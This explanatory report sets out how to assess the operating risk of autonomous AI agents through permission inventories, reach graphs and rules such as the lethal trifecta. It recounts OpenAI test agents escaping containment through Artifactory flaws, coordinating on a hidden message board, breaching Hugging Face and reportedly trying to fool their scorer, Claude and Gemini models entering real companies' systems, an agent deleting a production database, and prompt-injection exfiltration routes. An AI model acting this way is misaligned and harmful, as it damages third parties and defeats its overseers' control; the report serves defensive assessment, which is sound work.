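# How Deployment Scope and Run Duration Affect the Operating Risk of Autonomous AI Agents

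## What operating risk means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. People use agents to write software, operate websites and handle office work. A chatbot gives its user text, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent can edit a file, send an email or make a payment itself, so a mistake by the model can take effect before anyone sees it.

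Operating risk is the probability and severity of harm from one AI agent, in one setting, over a stated period of use. It depends on the model, the systems the agent can reach, the actions it is allowed to take there, how long it runs and how closely people watch it.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model can now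 use the file's contents to choose the next step. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user without requesting another tool call.

Bolin notes that one message from the user can set off hundreds of these calls. The agent's closing message is often the least important thing it produces. By the time the agent sends it, the changed files are already on the user's machine.

The model only produces text, which software called the harness turns into actions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. The paper distinguishes the harness from the environment, the task world in which the agent works. According to a summary by ZenML, a software vendor, a production harness also supplies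 credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems) and can stop or resume a run.

An operator can therefore block an action in the harness after the model requests it and before it runs. The blocking may have gaps. Codex has a sandbox that limits file and network access, but Bolin explains that it covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

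### Terms that are easy to confuse

A deployment is one agent as someone uses it, with its model, tools, credentials, instructions, environment and supervision. Deployment scope is the resources, systems, data and people the agent can reach, and what it may do to them. Run duration is the clock time from when the agent starts an assignment to when it stops. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Persistent state is the memory, files or settings that an agent keeps and uses in later work. Because of persistent state, problems that arise during a run can continue after it stops.

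A permission is an action the surrounding system lets the agent take, regardless of its instructions. A capability is something the model can do if it has the means. A model may be able to write a command that deletes a database, but the command will fail if the agent's credential only allows reading. A mediocre model with an administrator's credential is more dangerous, because it can delete the database by accident. Permissions also change for reasons other than capability. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine there, partly because models and safeguards improved, though someone still had to grant it.

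An enforced limit constrains an agent even when the model ignores its instructions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that allow an action, block it, or make the program stop and ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, whereas instructions in the prompt only shape what the model tries to do. An agent instructed never to publish code will probably comply, but if the operator removes its credential for the publishing server, it can't publish by that route even if it tries.

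Sources disagree on how far to rely on enforced limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that harm can come from misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, or an attack hidden in files, tools or web content. The company therefore sets fixed limits on the agent's files, network and execution environment, rather than relying only on approval prompts or the model's own safeguards. InfoQ reports that these limits have also failed, in some cases along network routes that Anthropic had deliberately left open. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed access controls are not enough for agents in open-ended surroundings, and that safety should come from the agent's own ability to anticipate failures. This is a reasonable aim for designers,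 but it is less help to someone assessing a deployment, because a cautious model may attempt fewer harmful actions but does not limit the damage when its caution fails. An assessor can also inspect a list of permissions far more easily than a model's dispositions.

Autonomy and scope are the easiest pair to confuse, perhaps because both tend to grow as an operator comes to trust an agent. Lecture slides from UT Austin separate them with two questions: "What can it touch?" for scope and "When must it ask?" for autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives two examples. An agent that can only call a calculator is nearly harmless, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback before continuing is less autonomous and could do much more damage.

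The same essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. Some usage data fit that view. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how long Claude Code works in a single turn. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose smoothly across several model releases, from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Anthropic reasons that if capability alone set the level of autonomy, each new model should have produced a jump. It suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes all contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so it also depends on who is using the tool.

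### The same model in two deployments

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists as a typical failure an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". Suppose the same model makes this mistake in two places.

In one deployment, a researcher gives an agent a copy of one project folder on a machine without a network connection. The run takes twenty minutes, and she checks the result before copying anything back. If the agent makes a mistake, she loses only the copy and the twenty minutes. In another, an agent uses an administrator's credential to tidy a company's shared storage every night. It starts deleting live contracts on Friday evening, and nobody checks until Monday. If the credential also gives access to the backups, the agent may have deleted those too.

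The error is the same in both places, and the model may be equally likely to make it in either. An incident is a harmful or unauthorized action that affects something outside the agent's own workspace, so the researcher has not had one.

Model risk comes from properties the model has in every deployment, namely its tendency to make errors, misbehave or follow an attacker's text, and any skills that make those failures worse. Deployment risk comes from connecting that model to particular tools and data, under particular supervision. In an April 2026 essay on trustworthy agents, Anthropic observed that most policy discussion centers on the model, although an agent's behavior depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together. The company's example is an agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network, which has different data access and stakes from the same agent on a personal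 phone. A good result in a developer's safety tests is therefore evidence about only one part of the deployment, and the operator has to examine the rest.

### How time, scope and supervision combine

Anthropic's engineering post divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In the company's judgment, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while wider access keeps raising the possible damage. The claim about likelihood is a developer's assessment of its own product, but an operator can check the claim about damage for a particular deployment by reviewing the agent's credentials.

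A longer run allows more opportunities for an incident, deployment scope limits the damage, and supervision determines how soon someone stops it. Syed and colleagues name nearly the same factors when they explain why agents differ from earlier systems: agents act over long sequences of steps, use tools that connect them to outside systems, and work between human checks. Their definition of an agentic system even specifies that people check on it far less often than it acts. An agent that makes several hundred tool calls between two checks can repeat a mistake many times, or build on it, before anyone notices.

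Exposure depends first on the number of copies and the hours they run, but scope can change the number of opportunities for harm as well as the damage. Suppose an operator gives a coding agent read access to a mailbox. Reading an email alters nothing, but anyone who can send one can now put text in front of the agent, and current models do not reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from other text. This gives outsiders a new way to attack the agent, known as prompt injection. In one benchmark that Syed and colleagues cite, prompt injection succeeded in roughly one case in four against an agent that used GPT-4, though that is an old model and the rate may not carry over to newer ones.

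Scope can also grow with time. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. This is standing authority, meaning credentials or permissions that stay valid after the task they were granted for. Approval to modify files, however, ends with the session. After a month of saved approvals, an agent may be able to do much more without asking than it could on its first day, even though nobody decided to widen its scope.

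### From levels of automation to agents

Engineers were grading the independence of machines long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) used a ten-level scale. At the top level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* back to this scale, through the levels of driving automation. The five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

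Researchers noticed early on that a supervisor's job changes along with the machine's. *Research Needs for Human Factors* (National Research Council, 1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had great responsibility and "very little to do". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) similarly said that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. It also divided the single scale into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore rate high on gathering information and low on acting.

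In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects to the single scale for a different reason. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control, but he argues that designers can have a great deal of both. The objection applies well to agents, since a person can let an agent work for an hour without interruption and still firmly limit its access and have a reliable way to stop it.

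Reach, meaning what a machine could affect, plays little part in these scales. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a machine independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. The definition covers who does the work, but not what else the machine could affect. That omission probably mattered little for an underwater manipulator, because the length of its arm limited its reach. A software agent's reach depends on its credentials, and an administrator can extend it within a minute.

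Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, shifted the focus from automation to agency. In their account, a system has more agency the more it can reach a goal without detailed instructions, affect the world without a human in between, act as if it pursues an objective, and plan over long periods. They point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency in this sense, because they work within the factory and affect only the product. They expect important harms to arise as agency increases, including delayed harms that build up from decisions too small to attract attention. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A supervisor who checked each of its decisions separately might have found no reason to block any of them.

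The paper argues for anticipating harm, using examples and trends in the field, but it does not measure how much harm a given increase in agency brings. It firmly rejects the idea that describing a system as agentic shifts responsibility onto the system. People remain responsible, and in a deployment they include whoever granted the access.

An assessor can evaluate a deployment in a fixed order. The assessor first lists everything the agent can reach, because nobody can judge a permission on a system missing from the list. The assessor then estimates the risk each permission adds and the exposure over the planned hours and number of copies, correcting for long runs because the agent's behavior and its supervisors' attention may both change along the way. Next, the assessor checks separately for catastrophic outcomes, which a low average can easily hide. Finally, the assessor classifies the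 deployment, sets limits on its scope and duration, and decides what would justify revising them.

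## Listing everything the agent can reach

An operator who uses the task description to list what an agent can reach will mostly list what the task needs. For an agent that drafts replies to customers, the list would include the support mailbox but omit an old backup key on the same machine. The assessor should therefore start from the deployment as it runs and list everything the agent can reach before considering what access it should have.

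### Seven kinds of entry

The order below saves work because each step identifies what to look up in the next. The tool settings list the credentials, the credentials give access to data stores, and the tools and data stores have network addresses. Every entry needs a record showing what somebody configured and a test showing what the system does.

| Entry | What to write down | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
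| Tools | Every command, plug-in and connected service the model can call | The tool list that the harness sends to the model | Call each tool once with harmless input, then try a command that the list omits |
| Credentials | Every password, key and token the agent can use or read, with its owner and expiry date | The list of grants in the company's identity system | Search the agent's machine for keys, and check what each one permits |
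| Data | Each data store, and whether the agent can read, change or delete its contents | The store's access list | Read, change and delete a dummy record |
| Network destinations | Addresses the agent can contact, directly or through an internal service | Firewall and proxy rules | From the agent's machine, try to contact an outside address that the rules forbid |
| Money and computing power | Payment cards, prepaid credit, paid services and the right to start new machines | The billing account, with its spending cap and quotas | Attempt a small purchase above a temporary low cap |
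| Other agents | Agents it can start, instruct or leave messages for | Harness settings, and the list of who can write to each shared store | Leave a harmless note from one copy and look for it from another |
| People | Anyone it can write to, and anyone who can send it text | Address books, channel memberships and outgoing-mail rules | Write to a test address outside the permitted list |

The assessor should run these tests from the agent's own environment with the agent's own credentials, since an engineer's laptop may be behind a different firewall. The assessor should also use dummy records and get consent from each system's owner, so that the tests don't cause incidents. If a test succeeds, the agent can take the action tested. A refusal is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the route the assessor tried.

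The list should show each limit next to the tool it applies to, since a sandbox such as Codex's may cover only some of the agent's tools. A key in a settings file counts as a credential even if no tool uses it, because an agent that can run commands can usually read the file.

An agent may acquire things that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which a Claude model set out to publish a software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. It needed an account there, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, without success. It then found a free email provider that would accept it, and registered on PyPI. An inventory made before the run would have listed neither account, yet the model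 obtained both with only an internet connection. If an agent can reach the open internet, the inventory's credentials entry has to include any account a stranger can sign up for.

### Direct, indirect and effective reach

An agent's direct reach is the set of systems it can use through its own tools and credentials. Its indirect reach is whatever it can use only through those systems, and its effective reach is both together. The easiest way to work out effective reach is to draw a graph. Each system is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one system to another when controlling the first lets the agent use the second.

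Suppose a software company permits an agent to answer tickets in its support system and change code in its repository. A build server automatically runs whatever code is in the repository. The build server holds a credential for installing new versions on the production server, which holds the password to the customer database.

```
agent → support system
agent → code repository → build server → production server → customer database
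```

To find the effective reach, the assessor starts with the set R₀ = {agent}. Each round forms Rₖ₊₁ by adding to Rₖ every system that has an arrow from a member of Rₖ, and the assessor stops when a round adds nothing. Here the first round adds the support system and the repository, the second the build server, the third the production server and the fourth the customer database. The fifth adds nothing, so the agent reaches five systems, although it connects directly to only two.

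A path continues through a system only if the agent can control that system, not merely use it. If the agent could read the repository but not change it, the build server would never run the agent's code, and the agent would reach two systems (assuming the code contains no passwords). If the agent could still change the repository but the company removed the installation credential from the build server, the agent would reach three. If a second person must approve every change to the repository, the arrow to the build server stays, with that condition written beside it. Judging how much risk each permission adds is a separate step, and it requires knowing which action each arrow stands for.

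The assessor should also trace the graph backwards, from valuable systems to the people who could influence them. Because the agent reads tickets and any customer can file one, a customer who succeeds with prompt injection has a path to the customer database, although nobody at the company decided to grant one.

Some arrows exist only if a piece of software has a flaw. A dotted line can mark each of these, with a note of what is supposed to block the path. Without them, the graph shows only the boundary the designers intended, which may differ from the agent's actual boundary.

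### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most public information about the break-in comes from two August 2026 documents. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI evaluation organization. For METR's investigation, two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

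OpenAI had designed the boundary with some care. Each run had its own container, a workspace with a command line and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents that needed to install software got it from an internal service called Artifactory instead of from public software libraries. The agents in the incident had no direct internet access and were not supposed to be able to communicate with one another.

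METR found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. According to OpenAI, they then ran code on 41 of the production machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way, they used a customer's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name and took over a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud provider. Separately, they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

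On the graph, a short path led from the agents to Artifactory, then to the internet, and then to Hugging Face through credentials that people had left exposed online. The inventory would have needed a dotted line between Artifactory and the internet, because that step depended on unknown flaws. Agents needed no such flaws to use the message board. In May, agents had built an earlier board with the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and METR notes that the permissions for installing packages were also enough to post on the July board. An assessor could have found that connection in an afternoon by leaving a note from one copy of the agent and looking for it from another.

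OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In either case, an assessor would have been wrong to leave Hugging Face off the list on the grounds that the task did not require it.

Detection was slow despite early signs. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new runs, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations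 on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these signs, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, investigators following up on the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials. This was how OpenAI learned, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had taken part in it.

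Neither document fully checks the other. METR looked mostly at July 7 to 13, used data that OpenAI supplied, and did not assess the extent of the security breach or verify OpenAI's report. The agent counts come from METR and the list of affected systems comes from OpenAI, which engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings.

### Evaluations connected to the internet by mistake

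OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. These runs took place in, or interacted with, an environment operated by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models exploited weak passwords and similar basic faults, and they mostly mistook the systems they found for part of the exercise.

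The package on PyPI came from one of these runs. It stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. An inventory of addresses the agent could contact would have missed this company, because the company's scanner fetched the package on its own. The agent could reach everyone who installs from the public registry.

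Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta's spokesperson told Hadas Gold of CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also promised a full retrospective. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Google's statement in The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), the model guessed or found credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test" and stopped in all three cases. Google had not disclosed the breaches publicly because, in its view, they did no damage.

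These cases are configuration errors, whereas the Hugging Face incident was an escape. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive says that the isolation controls were not set up as intended and that the models did not subvert them. He has an interest in describing the problem as a simple mistake that his company fixed within a day, but Anthropic's and Meta's statements agree with him on the cause. Some press coverage confuses the two kinds of incident. The Irish Times lists the Hugging Face breach among the tests involving Irregular, while OpenAI says it happened during internal evaluations in its own research environment. OpenAI did have a separate misconfigured test with Irregular, which SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* distinguishes from the escape.

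The two failures need different checks. One attempt to open an outside website from the test machine would have exposed the configuration error. In OpenAI's environment, the same attempt would probably have failed and given false reassurance, since the network controls did block at least one agent's direct attempt. To find the other route, someone had to ask what Artifactory itself could reach.

A deployment can also go wrong when the inventory is correct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have, but misjudged what the agents would do with it. AISI acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that some of them went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

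The public list of cases may be incomplete. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, August 7, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. By then Irregular had already told Google about the problem, and Google's case became public in September.

### How far tests resemble ordinary deployments

These were hacking tests with the safeguards turned down, so the results may not carry over to an office agent. OpenAI ran its agents without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that its customers get, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never meant to release. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the production harness and prompt of Codex could cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99 percent. The automatic reviewer would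 have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Anthropic's models had their safety training but lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the behavior.

The tasks were also unusual because they instructed the agents to break into something, and some were impossible. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that summarizes invoices has much less reason to probe its surroundings.

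The objection is right about frequency. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 and METR's 700 agents are not a sound basis for estimating how often a bookkeeping agent will break into another company. The claims about production safeguards are harder to rely on, because the developers made them after the event and METR did not assess the safeguards.

The objection doesn't apply to the errors in the inventory. A safeguard makes an agent less likely to use a connection shown on the graph, but it doesn't remove the connection. Artifactory connected agents that were supposed to be separate, and Irregular's machines were online, regardless of which model was running. Ordinary deployments also have shared package servers and contractors' environments, and they usually have real customer data instead of fictional targets.

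The probing had already begun on a task unrelated to hacking. On May 8, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. OpenAI reports that the agent worked at the problem for a long time and then tried, without success, to get out through Artifactory. This model was also in training without production safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about released products. However, missing files are a very common obstacle for office agents.

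### Signs of a faulty inventory

Several faults are visible on paper, before anyone runs a test.

Shared accounts are perhaps the most common problem. If ten agents use one login, it needs every permission that any of them needs, and nobody can tell from the logs which agent did what. OpenAI's research agents shared a single Artifactory credential across many workloads, by design. The inventory should list one credential per agent. If agents must share an account, it should list each of them as able to affect the others.

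Phrases such as "same access as the user" tend to obscure inherited permissions. An agent that runs under an employee's account can open whatever that employee's groups can open, including folders the employee has forgotten. Agents can also inherit permissions from machines, because code running on a server can often use the server's own credentials. On July 19, agents that had taken control of a cluster at OpenAI obtained access tokens for other internal services this way and used them to create new connections between the company's network and the internet. An agent with that kind of access can expand what it can reach, so the inventory should state whether the agent can change its own limits.

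Limits that exist only in the prompt are easy to spot from the wording. "The agent is instructed not to" describes an instruction, and so does "the agent has no internet access" if the only evidence is a sentence addressed to the model. To check, the assessor can delete that sentence in a test copy and attempt the action directly. If nothing blocks the action, the inventory should list it as available. In Anthropic's case, the sentence probably made things worse, because the models relied on it to conclude that real companies were simulated.

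Some entries in the list depend on information from another company. Anthropic did not validate the internet connections in its evaluation environment before the tests began, and it names that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. SC Media suggests asking an outside tester for the records a software team would keep about its own systems: which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what has changed since. The same request makes sense for any supplier that hosts an agent.

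An inventory can also be wrong because it misses old material. Also on July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. The new agents had no permission for this access. An inventory made before the last incident or network change is out of date until someone has searched for anything left behind.

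The simplest sign of an incomplete inventory is that it lists only systems the agent can reach directly. Almost any business system holds credentials for another, so a list with no indirect connections usually means nobody has looked for them.

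## Judging what each permission adds to the risk

The risk of giving an agent access to a mailbox depends on whether it can read, delete or send mail, and an inventory may record only that it has access. For each permission, the assessor needs to know what new harm it allows, how fast that harm can happen, whether anyone can undo it, and what an attacker would gain by taking over the agent through prompt injection.

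OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If an agent drafts a payment that a manager must release, its maximum completed effect is the draft, but if the agent can release the payment itself, the effect is the payment.

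### Eight permissions

The entries below describe typical systems, and an assessor should correct them for the system at hand.

| Permission | New harm | How fast | Can anyone undo it? | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Disclosure of private data, including facts that emerge from combining records | Seconds for a whole folder | Not once the data has leaked | Secrets, including passwords to other systems |
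| Write | False or damaged records | Seconds, though people may notice weeks later | Usually, if the system keeps old versions | Fraudulent entries, such as a changed bank account number |
| Delete | Lost data and stopped services | Seconds | Only from a copy that the agent can't delete | Sabotage, and removal of evidence |
| Run code | Anything the machine's credentials and network connections allow | Seconds for thousands of actions | It depends on what the code did | Control of the machine |
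| Communicate outside | Leaks, spam and false promises to customers | Immediately | Rarely | A way to get stolen data out, and a trusted name to use for fraud |
| Spend money | Direct losses and unwanted contracts | Seconds for a payment, hours for a computing bill | Sometimes, through a refund | Money |
| Grant access | Entry for people or programs that had none | Seconds, with the harm often coming later | Yes for the grant, but not for everything done with it | A way back in after the operator stops the agent |
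| Start other agents | More copies of the harms above | Minutes | Only if someone can find and stop every copy | More agents to direct, perhaps with wider permissions |

Whether a change is reversible depends on the system as much as on the permission. Overwriting a file destroys the old contents unless the system keeps versions, so permission to write may include permission to delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. Participants also considered how easily they could reverse an action. The paper says GitHub's coding agent can add changes to a separate branch of a project but cannot push them directly to the main one. If the agent writes bad code, a person can discard the branch.

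Permission to run code is the hardest to assess because it can include most of the others. A script can read a folder, send its contents to a website and delete the originals, even if the agent has no separate tools for these actions. The assessor should therefore count everything the account running the script can do.

A spending cap limits the amount of a payment but not the obligations that come with it. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task.

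An agent that grants access or starts other agents can cause harm that continues after its own run ends. If an agent creates a login for a contractor, stopping the agent does not cancel the login. OpenAI advises companies to verify that they have contained any access already issued and any work already delegated.

### What an agent can do by reading

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing records, but not from disclosing them. In another example from OpenAI's guide, an agent summarizes customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval limits what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the records and could disclose them by another permitted route. Even in normal operation, if the agent's harness runs on the company's machine and the model runs on the provider's, the harness may send the records to the provider as tool results. The company may have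 a contract that covers this disclosure, but it should check before granting access to medical files.

Separate records can also reveal more together than their owners intended. Suppose a company lets an agent read an anonymous staff survey and the staff directory. The survey gives each respondent's office, job title and starting year, and the directory lists the same details beside names. If only one accountant joined the Leeds office in 2019, the agent can link her name to her complaints about her manager. Each file's owner may have had good reason to approve access, but an assessor who considers the files separately would miss this risk.

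*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) puts permission to read a database in the highest of three risk tiers. Noyan tests software that decides which permissions an agent needs for each task. In the recommended configuration, unnecessary permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining risk, partly because of the weight Noyan gave the top tier and partly because the software granted this permission unnecessarily more often than any other.

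Models may be less likely to treat an attack as suspicious if it only reads data. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that models were more likely to treat attacks as suspicious when they involved destroying data or disrupting infrastructure. It tested four models with 500 prompt-injection attacks each in two agent designs. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose its steps as it went, and 79.05% when it planned first. The researchers crafted the attacks carefully, so these rates do not predict how often attacks on an ordinary agent will succeed.

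### Why separate scores mislead

Noyan measures exposure by scoring each permission and adding the scores, which is the simplest way to compare deployments. The paper lists four permissions worth 3 points, eight worth 2 and three worth 1, so an agent with all of them scores 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The total helps measure how much access a control removes, but it doesn't reflect which permissions occur together.

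Suppose two agents have permission to read a customer database, which adds 3 to each agent's risk score. One can also write to an internal log and the other can email anyone, and each of these permissions adds 2. Both agents total 5, but only the second can send the customer list to a stranger. This additional risk comes from combining database access with email, so no score for email alone can capture it. Raising the score for email would also penalize an agent that sends newsletters and has no access to private data.

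Eight permissions form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, even if the assessor counts access to all databases as a single permission. Few assessors will check every combination. Security practitioners have therefore proposed short rules for identifying the most dangerous ones.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known risky combination of permissions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, receives text that an attacker could control, and can communicate externally in ways that could leak data. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the text to make the agent send them the private data.

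Willison advises users to avoid the combination because he does not trust filters to block the attacks. Some vendors claim to catch 95% of them, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts would be about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real filters may do worse against someone who adapts. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses and adjusted their attacks as they went. They defeated most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the majority of the 12 had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

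Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta says that if a task requires all three properties, the agent needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

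An email agent that can read the whole inbox and send mail to anyone has the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the agent and tells it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

If the operator removes the sending tool, the agent no longer has an obvious way to leak the mail. But Willison points out that data can also leave through a link the user clicks or through any web request, including a request to load an image. If the agent's summary displays an image from an address the attacker chose, the request for that image can contain text from the inbox. The operator also has to block these routes to remove the trifecta.

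Even then, the agent may break Meta's rule, because it still has property C if it can delete messages or change mail filters. An attacker could make it delete a bank's fraud warning before the user reads it. The trifecta does not cover this attack because the attack steals no data. An email agent that only reads and summarizes, and makes no outside web requests, satisfies both rules. An attacker could still make its summary misleading, which Meta acknowledges as a lesser harm outside its rule.

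Meta also suggests ways to keep more of the agent's usefulness. The agent can write messages and wait for a person to approve each one, or it can send without approval but read only mail from trusted senders. Meta notes that approval fails if the user clicks through without reading. Limiting the agent to trusted senders can also fail, because an attacker may take over a trusted sender's account.

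Willison first praised the Rule of Two for covering more than data theft. He later added a correction to his post, objecting that Meta's diagram marks as safe the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state. An agent with those two properties can do harm even without access to private data. For example, a web page could instruct a browsing agent to submit hundreds of false complaints through another company's contact form. The rule is better used to find deployments that need supervision than to declare the others safe.

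### Accidents without an attacker

Both rules concern prompt injection. Meta explicitly excludes agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges from its rule. In one of its examples, a coding agent that works across a company's production systems satisfies the rule if it processes only trusted data, even though it can still delete the wrong database.

An agent did this in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*, founder Jer Crane said he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for routine work in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it on its own initiative. It used an access token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its backups,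 and the deletion took nine seconds.

The token made the deletion possible. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions across PocketOS's Railway infrastructure. If it had been restricted to the test environment, the same mistaken request would have produced an error. A separately stored backup would have reduced the loss but not prevented the deletion.

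Railway's design also mattered, because a person who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program's request deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The agent has the same permission as before, but a mistaken deletion is now far less serious.

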